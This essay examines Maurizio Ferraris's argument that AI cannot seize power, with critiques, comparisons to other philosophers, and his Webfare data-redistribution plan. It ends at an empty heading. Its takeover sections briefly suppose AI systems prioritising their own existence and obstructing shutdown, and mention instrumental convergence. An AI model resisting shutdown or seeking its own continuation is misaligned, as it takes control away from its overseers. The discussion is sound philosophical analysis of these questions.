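# Maurizio Ferraris on why artificial intelligence will not take over

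## Ferraris's philosophy of technology before 2023

Maurizio Ferraris (born 1956) is an Italian philosopher, professor of theoretical philosophy at the University of Turin and president of Labont, its Center for Ontology. He also writes regularly for Italian newspapers. He trained in hermeneutics, the study of texts and their interpretation, and later became a leading critic of its postmodern form, which tends to reduce facts to interpretations. He proposed new realism instead, the view that much of the world is the way it is whatever anyone thinks or says about it. His *Manifesto of New Realism* (2012) started a wide debate in Italy and abroad, as Fossati Levi (2023) notes in *Isteresi ed esteriorizzazione dell'umano*, a long interview with him.

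Ferraris rejects the idea that artificial intelligence could seize power from human beings. He argues that machines have no will, needs or fears, so the real questions are what people do with the technology, who owns the data they produce, and who receives the value made from it. This view is based on a theory of documents and a theory of why human beings need tools, both of which he developed before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

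### Debts and other recorded things

If Anna lends Bruno ten euros, the debt remains after he has spent the money, though it has no weight or location. According to Ferraris, the debt consists in a record, which may be a signed note, a line in a bank's database, or just what the two of them remember. If every such record were lost, including their memories, there would no longer be a debt to collect, even though Anna did hand over the money. A mountain, by contrast, would still exist if every record of it were lost.

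Documentality is the general form of this claim. Debts, marriages, money and academic degrees exist because people record acts that take place between them. In *Doc-Humanity*, the English translation of his *Documanità* (2021), Ferraris (2022) defines documentality as "the production of documents as a constitutive element of social reality". He adapts the idea from Jacques Derrida, whom he credits with most of his philosophical tools. Derrida held that nothing exists outside the text. In the interview with Fossati Levi, Ferraris narrows this to the claim that nothing *social* exists outside the text, which allows him to remain a realist about natural objects such as mountains while holding that social objects such as mortgages depend on texts.

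An example in Ferraris (2019), an article in *Responsività* on the difference between humans and automata, suggests that a record is not enough by itself. A man who moves ten euros from his right trouser pocket to his left has not lent himself ten euros, even if he documents the transfer. A debt needs at least two living parties who deal with each other, and Ferraris concludes that it is a conceptual mistake to ask a computer to be responsible for something or to stand as guarantor. The argument can go further than he takes it. An IOU in a script that no one can read binds no one, so somebody apparently has to take the record *as* binding. Ferraris is reluctant to give shared intentions that role; in *Doc-Humanity* he wants to find out how much recording can do without help from consciousness or intentionality. The loan shows convincingly that social things need records, but it does not show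 that they need nothing else.

### Hysteresis, from the flint to the Web

*Doc-Humanity* extends the theory of documents to nearly everything. Ferraris borrows the word hysteresis from the natural sciences, where it refers to a lag in which an earlier event still affects the present. He uses it for any trace that outlasts its cause and can therefore be used again. Examples include washing that dried in the sun and stays dry after sunset, the genes and sometimes wealth that a child inherits, and the earlier straws still on the camel's back when the last one breaks it.

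Ferraris divides hysteresis into four functions. The first is recording, in which something leaves a trace, and the second is iteration, in which whatever has left a trace can be used again. Fossati Levi (2023), in a Spanish review of the book, illustrates iteration with a chipped flint. Someone who spends an afternoon shaping a flint, instead of tearing at a carcass by hand, saves effort on every later carcass because the flint keeps the shape it was given. Ferraris calls this capitalisation and applies the term to hoes, phones and money as well.

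Alteration, the third function, occurs when enough repetitions produce something different in kind. One phone's location reveals very little, but a large number of phones in the same field probably means there is a concert. The last function, interruption, is the stopping of a process, which for a living being means death. According to Ferraris, interruption gives the other functions their point, because only a creature with limited time has reason to care how a process turns out.

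The same scheme explains why he thinks the Web matters. He calls it the largest recording system humankind has ever developed. With older media, the message came first and the recording came later, if at all; the BBC, for example, routinely wiped its television archive until 1978. Online, the order is reversed. A person who watches a video on a phone unintentionally leaves a record of the time, the place, the pauses and the people who received the link. Ferraris supports this with large numbers, including 23 billion connected devices. He also repeats a claim from 2013 that the previous two years had produced 90 percent of the world's stored documents, and concedes that it is hard to prove. His argument doesn't depend on that claim, since the reversal would matter even at a tenth of the volume.

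He contrasts this picture with that of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes the digital world as an "infosphere". In *Web tolemaico e web copernicano*, Ferraris (2021) calls an account that starts from information Ptolemaic and one that starts from documents Copernican. In the Ptolemaic account, people have ideas and put them online. In the Copernican account, they simply act, leaving traces from which someone else later extracts information. Artificial intelligence is then something old on a new scale. *Doc-Humanity* equates it with the recording, archiving, profiling and reuse of human forms of life. This fairly describes the material such systems learn from, but leaves open what they might do once they have learned.

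### The animal that kept the stick

Ferraris's explanation of why recording matters so much to humans in particular begins with a contrast between organisms and mechanisms. An organism is a living body that takes in energy to hold itself together, grow and reproduce. Once it dies, it cannot be revived. A mechanism is a device that someone can switch off and later switch on again. Ferraris asks the reader to imagine a computer buried in a dry, safe place next to a corpse. After a year, only the computer would start up again.

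From this he derives two kinds of purpose. An internal purpose is a being's own, as when an organism lives in order to live. An external purpose comes from a maker or user, such as writing for a pen or sitting for a chair. Ferraris (2023) observes in *Archeologia dello spirito* that a thermostat has no intention of regulating the temperature, whereas any newborn mammal wants its mother's milk. He thinks less of internal purpose than philosophers since Kant, who have tended to treat it as the nobler kind, and he describes it as the shadow of a purpose. Strictly speaking, he says, it means only that organisms have no goal beyond their own survival, and a human being, unlike a hammer, serves no external purpose.

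Human beings are also bad at surviving. They have no fur, fangs or claws. At some point their ancestors stood up, which freed the hands for handling things and the mouth for speech, but the new posture also had disadvantages. Infants are now born before they are ready and need years of care, backs give out, and old people need a stick to lean on. A great ape may use a stick to knock down fruit, but it then leaves the stick under the tree, whereas a human takes it along. The ape never needs a crutch because it can always go back to four legs. Ferraris attributes his account of apes' habits to "the experts" without naming any, though his case depends less on apes' ingenuity than on their ability to manage without tools. He does not credit the brain for the difference, since dolphins have larger brains but stayed in the water, where they cannot light a fire and sit around it telling stories.

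A tool first fills a gap, but more importantly, it then changes its user. Ferraris counts weddings and law courts as technical equipment, along with sticks, and all such equipment has external purposes built in. Rousseau's natural man, alone in his forest, could not have wanted to become an associate professor, because that wish is only possible once universities exist. In the interview with Fossati Levi, Ferraris describes the result as a circle in which an organism that has only its own survival to pursue makes mechanisms that are for something, and these in turn give the organism things to live for. The organism can also fail at these things, which is why humans ask what the point of it all is and lions, as far as anyone knows, do not. Each new device also creates new gaps. As Fossati Levi remarks in the review, the phone solved the problem of reaching people but created the need to stay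 reachable.

This process gives people a second nature, the social and technical world that shapes them on top of their biology. Ferraris writes that children are born able to eat and sleep but need drill for everything else. They learn to stand, talk, sit properly at table and read by imitating and repeating, which he says takes more effort than training a Prussian soldier. Even feelings have to be learned this way, so courtly love is hardly the same emotion as the sorrows of Anna Karenina.

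For Ferraris, the human being is therefore halfway between the animal and the automaton. He calls the combination responsiveness, meaning an organism's capacity to be irritated by the world, strengthened by the resources of a mechanism. He places intelligence on the automaton's side. When a supermarket scanner fails and the cashier types in the number under the barcode, the cashier has not understood the price of the carrots any better than the scanner would have. The cashier differs from the scanner in having a body, with senses, memories and attachments. So the claim that machines cannot want power, which the 2019 article already makes in passing, does not depend on machines being stupid.

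### Ferraris and the posthumanists

Posthumanism is a family of views that deny humans a privileged place and treat the line between human and machine as open or dissolving. Ferraris rejects the word "posthuman" because it presents an old condition as new. If humans came into being when an organism first took up a tool, such as a stick, they have always been more than their biology, and there was never a purely human stage to leave behind. He uses the same argument against what he calls the Rousseau syndrome, the nostalgic belief that history has deformed a fixed human nature to which people ought to return. Giacomini and Taddio (2021), in *Maurizio Ferraris. Documanità*, describe the resulting position, which gives humans no fixed essence but still puts them at the centre, as both anti-essentialist and humanist.

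This is a good argument against a label, but it is less clear whether it applies to what posthumanists believe. An essay from the same years is a useful test. Francesca Ferrando, who teaches philosophy at New York University, wrote "Who is Afraid of Artificial Intelligence? A Posthumanist Take on the AI Takeover Scenario" for *HumaniTies and Artificial Intelligence*, a collection that Grunert, Craglia and colleagues (2022) edited with support from the European Commission's research centre. The essay's opening paragraph defines the human as the animal that makes tools out of tools, a definition Ferraris could have accepted.

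Ferrando argues that AI has, in a sense, already taken over. Much of humanity could not survive without electricity and machines, and the food supply relies heavily on AI. The May 2021 cyberattack on the Colonial Pipeline in the United States showed how fragile such dependence is. The popular story of rebellious machines misdescribes this situation by setting "us" against "them". In that story, humans may lose their dominance, but it doesn't specify which humans had it, and people shut out of power by racism and sexism never did. Ferrando compares the sharp division between human and machine to those between male and female or white and black, which have also helped some people to dominate others.

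The story can also help bring about the feared outcome. Ferrando's example is Elon Musk, who warns that AI may come to treat people like house pets and whose company Neuralink develops brain implants so that humans can keep up. On this approach, people must become machines to beat the machines, and they give private companies access to their neural data in the process. Ferrando objects to fear as the motive but does not oppose the devices themselves, since similar ones already treat Parkinson's disease. Ferrando also agrees with Musk that AI needs a regulator. According to the English abstract that accompanies the Russian translation, Ferrando (2025), *Кто боится искусственного интеллекта*, the real source of danger is the human intentions behind the technology.

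The two philosophers nearly agree on this last point. Ferraris writes that a person facing a gun is a slave to whoever holds it, not to the gun, and that speaking of government by algorithms is like blaming the daggers for the plot against Caesar. Even their apparent disagreement over whether a takeover has happened is mostly about wording. Ferrando uses "takeover" to mean dependence. Ferraris insists that humans do depend on technology, since he thinks they would starve without it, but he denies that this amounts to being ruled.

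Ferraris and Ferrando disagree about whether humans hold a privileged place. For Ferraris, machines always need a living being, most often a human, to give them a purpose, and a battery charger would have none in a world without people. Ferrando had already written that "anthropocentrism will not save humanity", in an essay that ends by suggesting that technology is already aware, because awareness is the mark of existence. The essay offers no argument for this, and on such a broad definition a stone would also be aware. Readers can at least check Ferraris's distinction between what dies and what restarts against cases. Ferrando is stronger on the question of which humans are meant. *Doc-Humanity* does say that people can be slaves to other people, but the "we" it describes as masters of the machines includes both the platform owner and the delivery rider.

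Ferrando and Ferraris also differ on whether technology is neutral. Ferrando says it is not, and cites racist and sexist biases in algorithms. Ferraris's example of a dagger waiting for a conspirator suggests that it is, but his own anthropology suggests otherwise. He holds that tools reshape the people who use them and give them new aims, so the dagger is a poor model of a tool. He can answer that these aims matter to people only because people are alive and short of time, while it makes no difference to a phone whether anyone replies to a message. That answer preserves his claim that purposes matter only to the living, but he would have to admit that tools influence what people want.

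## 2023–2024: why he thinks a machine cannot want power

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in early May to speak freely about the risks, the Brazilian institute IHU Unisinos (2023) reported. Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which the heads of several leading AI companies signed.

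Some philosophers disliked the tone. Gerben Bakker, in *Het monster van AI blijkt vooral de weerspiegeling van menselijk gebrek*, complained that doom-thinking had become dangerously fashionable. Ferraris seems not to have answered either text directly. According to the blog post *If ChatGPT is just a tool* (2024), he published an article in *Corriere della Sera* in December 2023 whose title called ChatGPT just a tool. In March 2024 he replied in full to the general alarm with *Intelligence as a human life form* (Ferraris, 2024), published in the *Journal of Responsible Technology*. He mentions neither letter there, but he describes the main worry about generative AI as the fear that "robots seize power". He wants to calm that fear by showing that AI is one more tool with many predecessors.

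### Desire and the flat battery

The argument relies on his older contrast between organisms and mechanisms. Set out in order, it runs as follows:

1. A tool serves a purpose that its maker or user has set from outside.
2. An organism has no purpose beyond itself, and it lives a single life, which runs from birth to death and cannot restart.
3. Needs, fears and desires, including the desire for power, arise from living such a life.
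4. A machine is a tool and has no such life, since someone can switch it off and on again.
5. A machine therefore has no needs, fears or desires.
6. A takeover "propelled by a blind will to power" is therefore implausible.

Ferraris had illustrated the claim about tools a year earlier, in *L'animale interdisciplinare* (2023). He observes that a computer cannot wonder what its existence means, because its program has already assigned the meaning. In this respect it is no different from a knife, "even a Swiss one".

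The conclusion follows only if needs and desires arise solely from a mortal life, as Ferraris believes they do. In the interview with Fossati Levi, he explains that a body has a metabolism to feed, so it has to look ahead, even if only to where to have dinner tonight. Time makes no difference to a mechanism, which could stand in the same place for eternity. A computer with a flat battery switches off; it doesn't suffer or fight another computer for its battery.

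This is a believable account of where human and animal desires come from, but it gives no reason why desires could not have another source. The battery example also conflates suffering from a lack of electricity with acting to get more. A robot vacuum cleaner with a low battery presumably doesn't suffer either, but it stops work and drives back to its charging station. It leaves other vacuum cleaners alone because nobody has built it to do otherwise.

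Ferraris makes the difficulty worse by adding that all organisms, "from the simplest to the most sophisticated", have will, fears and desires. A bacterium that swims towards sugar would then have a desire. If swimming towards sugar is enough for a desire, it is hard to see why a robot vacuum cleaner driving towards a socket doesn't have one too. If a desire also has to involve feeling, the bacterium probably has none. Ferraris could reply that the bacterium will die without sugar, whereas the vacuum cleaner has nothing to lose. That difference is real, but an observer couldn't use it to predict what either will do next.

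### Thamus and the television

The paper opens with a precedent for today's alarm about AI. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells an Egyptian story in which the demigod Thoth brings Pharaoh Thamus several inventions, including writing. Thoth recommends writing as a *pharmakon* for memory, meaning a remedy, because people will be able to look things up in their notes. Thamus takes the word in its other Greek sense, poison. He says that people who depend on notes will stop exercising their memories, and that a text without its author at hand will either give readers no answer or mislead them. Socrates also asks whether anyone would trust a doctor who had learned medicine only from books. Ferraris compares such a doctor to people who diagnose themselves on the Internet.

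He also suggests a motive for the complaint. The elementary schools of Attica had begun to teach writing, and Plato ran a school. If people could learn from books, they might no longer pay for live teaching, so the new technology threatened philosophers well before it threatened manual workers.

An anonymous journal reviewer objected that the same criticism would apply to Wikipedia, or to the Internet as a whole. Ferraris agrees and thinks this helps his case, since people once said such things about Wikipedia. He cites a survey in which a quarter of respondents thought that AI harms memory. In *L'animale interdisciplinare* he had already proposed, as a general rule, that fear of a new technology makes the previous one look natural. He imagines a parent telling a child to stop getting stupid in front of the phone and watch some television. Heidegger thought that the typewriter, unlike handwriting,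 betrayed the purity of thought, although Plato had attacked handwriting.

The history is a good reason not to treat alarm as evidence of danger, but the parallel fits worries about memory and false knowledge much better than worries about a takeover. Thamus worried about what readers would lose, not that texts might act on their own. Plato also complained that a text cannot answer questions, but a chatbot can.

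The fable of Thamus can be read another way, even on memory. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024), Ragnar Fjelland, an emeritus professor at the University of Bergen, retells it to show that progress brings losses. He accepts that weaker memories were a small loss compared with the gain of writing, but he thinks that people who stop practising a skill can lose much more. In 1995, the satellite navigation antenna of the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* came out of position about an hour after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The crew trusted the equipment and sailed on for thirty hours without noticing that they were off course. The officer on duty failed to see an important buoy and did not report it, and the ship ran onto a sandbank.

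### A borrowed word and a lawnmower

Ferraris thinks the word "intelligence" is partly to blame for the fear that AI might seize power. He considers "artificial intelligence" a catachresis, a term borrowed for lack of a better one because of some vague resemblance, like the "leg" of a chair or the "neck" of a bottle. A human leg does resemble a cat's paw, but it could not do the job of a table leg. Someone who fears an AI takeover, he writes, has made the same kind of mistake as someone who seriously expects a table leg to walk off.

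According to Ferraris, intelligence in the proper sense belongs to the human form of life. Within that form of life, people can say that Tom is cleverer than Dick, or that Harry is a genius although he cannot tie his shoes. Ferraris rejects a wider definition, on which any system is intelligent if it acts in an environment, uses information and makes decisions. He objects that opening a box correctly would then count as intelligent, though a complete idiot can do it.

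He may well be right about the word. But a person can concede that and still fear a takeover, because the fear concerns what a system does when it acts on information, whatever anyone calls it. The table leg comparison doesn't settle the matter either. People know that table legs stay put because they know how tables work. Robot legs are also legs only by analogy with animals, yet engineers have built robots that walk on them.

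Ferraris compares AI to an enormous library, like the Library of Babel, that can interact with its readers. He also compares it to an automatic lawnmower, which he considers simpler than AI but not fundamentally different. People expect the mower to cut the grass for them, not to take control.

A lawnmower feels safe, however, both because it wants nothing and because it can only cut grass. Ferraris himself concedes that the second reason does not apply to artificial intelligence, since machines can be "infinitely more skilled". He still says that artificial intelligence can never surpass natural intelligence, because only a being with a body can have intentions, fears, hopes and feelings, which together make up what he calls a soul. That is why, in his view, people put questions to ChatGPT and not the other way round.

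He can make this concession because he regards much of human intelligence as artificial. He told Fossati Levi that when he says six times six is thirty-six, he is only repeating a rhyme he learned with some effort at primary school. Most people can multiply long numbers easily with pen and paper but hardly at all in their heads. He also writes that the mind is no more designed for knowledge than the nose is for spectacles. So he has no professional pride to defend when a machine calculates or writes better than he does. But once he grants machines unlimited skill, his whole case for safety depends on their lack of a will, and an error about what drives a very capable machine would do far more harm than an error about a mower.

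### The reviewer's objections

Ferraris printed the reviewer's objections in the paper alongside his answers. In the most serious one, the reviewer argued that human beings may not be as free of outside purposes as Ferraris supposes. Some biologists treat people as tools for passing on genes, and some sociologists define them by their functions in society. Avoiding danger and seeking pleasure could be rules that govern human behaviour, much as ChatGPT's programming keeps it from saying immoral things. People also gather data through their senses, just as AI systems do through cameras and Internet texts. The reviewer added that today's systems are still simple, but later ones "might come to prioritize their own existence", which would give them a kind of internal purpose.

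Ferraris concedes that society gives people many external purposes. He adds that one could deny free will and still hold that an organism has an internal purpose. But he insists that a beaver or a human being exists for a radically different reason from a hammer or ChatGPT, which people made to meet human needs. He also argues that in organisms, biology ultimately prevails over whatever society adds, while a machine stays inert until a human being intervenes. He accepts that someone could attribute an internal purpose to a machine, but calls such a purpose "a simulation originating from human agency".

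The reason a thing exists is a poor guide to how it will behave. Breeders produced dairy cows for milk and sheepdogs for herding, so both exist partly to serve human purposes. They still get hungry and frightened, and a sheepdog may chase the postman, though breeders didn't intend that. Ferraris would presumably answer that cows and dogs are alive. That is true, but then being alive explains their desires, and why they exist no longer matters to the argument.

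His remark about simulation also applies to some simulations better than others. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, but a simulated chess player wins real games. It protects its king without fearing its loss, and knowing that doesn't help its opponent. Ferraris has a good case if the question is whether a machine's survival *matters to the machine*. But a machine with only a simulated purpose could still get in the way of a person trying to switch it off.

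A purpose that comes from a human can still escape human control. An instruction to a machine is an example of Ferraris's own concept of hysteresis, in which a trace outlasts its cause. The machine will keep following the instruction even if the person who gave it has left or misjudged its consequences. Like a car parked on a hill, which is inert until someone releases the brake, a machine can need a person to start it and then continue without one.

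None of this shows that future systems *will* put their own existence first. The reviewer raised this as a possibility but did not explain how it would happen. AI risk researchers do have an explanation, called instrumental convergence. They argue that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Ferraris does not discuss this argument. He cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which sets it out at length, only as an example of the belief that AI is an unprecedented break.

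### Barry Smith's different route

Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, reaches a similar conclusion from a premise that Ferraris doesn't need. With Jobst Landgrebe, a mathematician who runs an AI business, Smith wrote *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), which he presented in Turin, where Ferraris teaches. In a newspaper interview about the book, *L'intelligenza artificiale non dominerà il mondo* (Soldavini, 2024), Smith says that human languages and societies are complex systems made up of further complex systems, which no one can model mathematically. He considers "narrow" AI, for tasks such as translation, extremely useful, but calls a general AI with powers equal to those of human beings a chimera.

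Fjelland, who reviewed the book, summarizes its argument that general AI is mathematically impossible. To build an AI that simulates a system, engineers need a mathematical model of that system, and no one can build a complete model of a complex system such as the human brain. One of the book's examples is the length of a pause in conversation. The right length depends on whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, on their social standing, and on whether one of them has just looked at a phone. A machine would have to understand the whole situation to get it right.

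In an earlier interview, *Why AI will never rule the world* (Dormehl 2022), Smith also argued that a machine that cannot have a will cannot have an evil will, so the only thing to fear is the people who use it, as with guns. Ferraris's argument is very similar, but the two deny machines a will for different reasons. Smith's reason is that no one can model the will mathematically, which is also why he denies machines intelligence, while Ferraris's is that machines do not live and die.

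Fjelland accepts that general AI is impossible but rejects the conclusion that machines will never rule. He means "rule" figuratively and does not expect a robot revolt. His point is that technology changes people, as the phone has changed how they walk down the street, and that many leading figures in Silicon Valley believe its progress is inevitable. This is close to Ferrando's use of "takeover" for dependence. Fjelland goes further in an aside about the politicians of the last decade, where he wonders how much intelligence a ruler needs and says he cannot exclude the possibility that idiots may rule the world. The aside is a joke, but it is also a fair reply to Smith, who has to show that ruling requires what machines lack. Ferraris likewise has to show that ruling requires a will.

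Events have counted against the argument from ability. Landgrebe told Dormehl in September 2022 that when customers asked him to build chatbots, he said they wouldn't work. ChatGPT came out two months later. In April 2024 Smith told Soldavini that the enthusiasm for language models was already fading. Three months later, AI systems from Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest that asks school students for full proofs. That was a silver-medal score. In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six, enough for gold. In 2026 AI models also solved open research problems in mathematics.

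Smith could classify these proofs as narrow AI, as he does chess and medical diagnosis. They also don't undermine his claim that no one can write down a complete model of a brain. But they are strong evidence against his inference from that claim to a limit on what machines can do, because the models found the proofs without anyone first modelling a mathematician. His denial that machines can have a will depends on the same inference, so it is also weaker now.

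The models' Olympiad proofs do not affect Ferraris's argument about the will. He had already allowed that machines might become infinitely skilled, and a proof is no evidence that the system wanted to find it. His picture of AI as a library has aged less well, because at the Olympiad the models did the searching that a library's readers have to do themselves. The Library of Babel, in the story by Jorge Luis Borges, contains every possible book, so it must include a solution to each Olympiad problem, but a reader would have to find it among countless volumes of nonsense and many proofs that are almost right.

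## Responsibility, data and who receives the value, 2019–2025

In March 2019, years before ChatGPT, Ferraris (2019) complained in the newspaper *il manifesto* that the debate on artificial intelligence was mostly about ethics. People asked whether machines would spy on them or make dangerous decisions, as self-driving cars might. He considered both worries legitimate, but he took the success of Instagram as a sign that people care little about privacy, and he thought no machine would ever drive as badly as a drunk. The debate reminded him of the League of Nations, which made grand declarations of principle while an economic crisis in Germany was giving rise to Nazism.

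He considered the automation of all production the central point. A machine, he argued, has no needs or rights and never gets tired, so it always costs less than a worker. He predicted that machines would soon do even the jobs people cite as proof that human toil survives, such as delivering parcels and picking tomatoes. Meanwhile, anyone who watched a video or used a social network was producing valuable data without pay. He wanted Europe to tax platforms on the data they collect as well as on their advertising revenue, and to redistribute the money. More than seven years later, people still deliver parcels and pick tomatoes, so he was wrong about the speed, but this doesn't affect his question about who gets the money.

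### A knife with a rounded tip

The 2024 paper ends with an attack on machine ethics. Ferraris recalls that over about twenty years, moral alarm about the Internet moved from privacy to unpaid labour and then to robots seizing power, and each time the proposed answer was more ethics. He replies that people cannot make AI moral, just as they cannot make a knife moral. A table knife's rounded tip embodies an ethical principle, but it doesn't make the knife a moral agent. Programmers can likewise build ethics into an algorithm, but it remains a mechanism. Ferraris argues that only an organism could be a moral agent, and that being an organism is not enough, since it makes no sense to speak of "beaver ethics".

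Ferraris therefore leaves responsibility with people, though he has a low opinion of them. He writes that committing genocide is as human as obeying the categorical imperative, and that the world is full of fools and scoundrels. He finds it odd that critics respond by trying to improve the machines. He also dislikes the role this gives humanists, who enter technology like military chaplains, to supply morality while the engineers supply knowledge. He wants humanists to propose practical remedies that increase social justice.

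Much of the work called AI ethics, however, consists of rounding the tip. Engineers try to stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a weapon, or check a hiring program for bias. Ferraris accepts that such design is possible, and it doesn't require the machine to be an agent, so his argument counts only against the much smaller project of turning machines into moral agents.

Ferraris's knife argument rules out holding the machine responsible, but it doesn't settle which person is responsible, as his own example of the self-driving car shows. With an ordinary car, the driver is responsible, and the rules of the road have turned ethics into practice. Ferraris asks whether the user, the machine or the programmer is responsible when a self-driving car malfunctions. He complains that such questions multiply without bringing anyone closer to a solution.

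Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist at dusk. The passenger was reading, as the manufacturer had said passengers could. The programmers never wrote a rule about cyclists at dusk, because the car learned from recordings of other drives. A manager chose the release date, and an official approved the model. Human beings are responsible for the accident, but the cyclist needs to know which of them will pay. To decide that, a country needs rules on liability and insurance, much like the rules of the road that Ferraris approves of, and whoever writes them has to work through the questions he finds tiresome.

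### What Floridi leaves off the list

Ferraris makes a similar complaint about Luciano Floridi, whose account of the Web he had called Ptolemaic. In the same 2021 essay, Ferraris places a much larger "docusphere" of records beneath Floridi's "infosphere". Both depend on a "biosphere" of living people, who go online because they have needs. He compares the docusphere to a book in Hungarian, which most users can recognize as a book but only the platforms have the tools to read.

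Floridi's list of the infosphere's problems includes online trust, hacking, surveillance, privacy and cyberwar. Ferraris accepts that these problems are real but thinks most of them have no final solution, and he points out that the list omits the unpaid work of users. A person looking for a restaurant sees a notice about how much the platform cares about privacy. The person cares more about finding the restaurant, so they accept the cookies and leave a record that the platform can use.

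Floridi could add unpaid work to his list without giving up the word "infosphere". Ferraris concedes that the records are information for anyone able to read them. Ferraris's distinction is still useful because it draws attention to who can read them, which is often easy to miss when using a general term like "information".

Ferraris also considers the objection that users already get a fair deal, because platforms give them free libraries and record collections and automation lowers the prices of what they buy. He answers that the Web would have no purpose without human needs, whereas humanity managed without the Web until about thirty years ago. This shows that users are indispensable, but customers are also indispensable to a bakery and still pay the baker, so it doesn't show that users are underpaid.

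### How Webfare would work

Webfare is Ferraris's proposal to fund social welfare with the value of the data people produce online. The proposal starts from the fact that consumption is recorded. In *Webfare*, Ferraris (2021) distinguishes semantic data, which record acts such as sending a message, from syntactic data, which record facts that nobody meant to communicate. A driver who breaks the speed limit produces syntactic data, and so does a viewer whose pupils widen at something interesting.

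A single record, such as the location of one phone, means little by itself. A platform can compare it with many others, and uses the results to sell advertising, profile customers and automate tasks. Users own their data only formally, because they have nobody else's records to compare it with, no tools to analyse it and no way to sell it. In an opinion piece that AgroToday republished, Ferraris says that a person who collected all their own data would be like someone who keeps every train ticket, shop receipt and seaside postcard.

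The legal basis is Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. It entitles people to receive the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable format, and to pass them on to another organisation. Lawmakers designed this right to protect privacy, but Ferraris wants to use it to raise public money. The right does not cover the conclusions a platform has drawn by comparing users, which Ferraris himself says hold the value. Whoever receives the data therefore has to compare users again to draw those conclusions.

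This task falls to an intermediary. In the manifesto *WEBFARE*, Ferraris (2023) calls it a "Bank of Virtue", though it could also be a hospital, a university or a cooperative. With its members' permission, it requests their data from the platforms and combines this data with the records it already holds. It can then sell what it learns and charge platforms for permission to use its members' data. Ferraris thinks a small institution could compete because it already has its members' data in order, whereas a platform has to rely on algorithms.

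The proceeds go to social needs. A health authority, for example, could sell anonymised medical and social media data to fund health spending. A bank could support people and firms in difficulty. Members take part voluntarily and give up their own share, much as Italian taxpayers can assign 0.8% of their income tax to a church or to the state.

Ferraris illustrates this with the example of a bank that makes a billion euros a year from the data of its one million account holders. Shared equally, the money comes to 1,000 euros each, or about 83 euros a month. If the account holders give up their shares, the bank can instead pay 10,000 euros each to 100,000 poor people who have a mobile phone but no bank account and who open a data account there.

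The billion is an invented figure, and it looks high. In the same manifesto, Ferraris puts Europe's digital data economy at 94 billion euros in 2019, or roughly 200 euros for each of the European Union's about 450 million inhabitants. At that rate, the data of a million account holders would bring in 200 million euros, enough to pay 20,000 people 10,000 euros each if the bank captured all the value and had no costs.

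Ferraris expects the data to be worth much more when combined with financial records, which the 94 billion leaves out. He may be right, but he admits that no public market exists to confirm it. His example is the information that lets airlines fill their planes. Outsiders cannot tell what it is worth, because the platform and the airline agree on the price in private. He hopes a market will form once institutions other than the platforms start trading data.

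### Robot basketball

Webfare also depends on Ferraris's claim that things have value because someone needs or wants them. Since he holds that machines have no needs, a world of automata would contain no value. In *Human labor changes, but leftist thought is stuck in the past*, a newspaper article from May 2019, he grants that a mechanical arm can beat any NBA star at three-point shots. But he says that no human being would watch robots play basketball, and that it makes no sense to build a robot audience. In the piece that AgroToday republished, he adds that an inventor could make a machine that bakes pizza but not one that eats it.

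Ferraris concludes that nobody could gain by replacing human beings altogether. Machines may replace people as producers but cannot replace them as consumers, so he proposes to recognise consumption as work. The philosopher Roberta De Monticelli objected that a world where everyone is a consumer reminded her of *Brave New World*. Ferraris replied that Auschwitz was at its core a factory, with conscientious workers, so there is nothing noble about work as such. That is true, but it doesn't show that a life of consuming is good. He has a better reply in his 2021 article on Webfare, where consumption includes books and education. He writes that a lion stops once it has eaten, whereas a child who has escaped hunger will want to play, and may later join a gang or win a Nobel Prize.

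The argument gives little comfort to someone who fears losing a job, because companies need customers who can pay, and those can be the rich or other companies. Ferraris sees part of this problem. In the manifesto he writes that if automation leaves consumers without work, they cannot buy goods and the system collapses, so he wants Webfare to give them money. But he also writes that the Web's dependence on human needs gives people "incalculable power" over technology. That does not follow, because a business can depend on people without giving them any say in how it uses what they produce.

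### Digital communism and the Turin project

*Comunismo digitale*, which Einaudi published in 2025, presents Webfare as a political programme. In an interview with *La Stampa*, quoted on the Webfare project's website, Ferraris defines digital communism as giving back to humanity the potential value it produces on the Web, mostly by consuming. Unlike earlier communism, it would involve no expropriation or violence.

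The book contrasts this programme with two existing systems. In the United States, people are free but may be left to starve, and the value of their data goes to very few people. China redistributes the value but limits freedom. According to the publisher's summary, Donald Trump's attempt to control the platforms would produce a tyranny without redistribution. Ferraris proposes digital communism as a fourth way, and he thinks Europe is the place for it because Europeans have a legal right to their data.

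He defended the idea in December 2025 against Paolo Benanti and Sebastiano Maffettone, who had criticised American "surveillance capitalism" in *Corriere della Sera* and called for an ethics in defence of the human. In *Il treno nascosto dei dati*, published in the same newspaper, Ferraris (2025) replies that they had forgotten China and that an ethical wish changes nothing in the world. He would rather use the data to supplement pensions, pay for health care and support people who have lost their jobs but still produce data. Apart from the ordinary risk of failure, the main obstacle he names is the privacy rules, which he says confuse freedom with secrecy. Yet Article 20 is one of those rules. The law gives people control over their data, and the limits on what a Bank of Virtue may do with the data serve the same purpose.

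Italy's Ministry of University and Research has also funded the idea, granting 1.53 million euros to WEBFARE, a project of the University and the Polytechnic of Turin. Ferraris leads it with Tania Cerquitelli, a computer scientist at the Polytechnic. The Polytechnic is to build a platform with a "data pedigree", which would let users trace what happens to each item of data. In its November 2025 announcement, the Polytechnic also promises algorithms that would give more people access to loans and insurance. However, insurers could equally use better data to turn risky customers away.

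The announcement describes a possible trial with a Swiss pension fund. Members could hand over a "digital twin" of their data, and the fund would earn money from it instead of asking them for higher contributions. The trial would be a useful test of what such data can earn, but it would benefit people who already have a pension, whereas in the manifesto the account holders give up their share for those who have less. The Webfare website had news up to March 2026, consisting of lectures, interviews and press coverage. It listed no research findings, working platform or completed trial.

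### Objections to the plan

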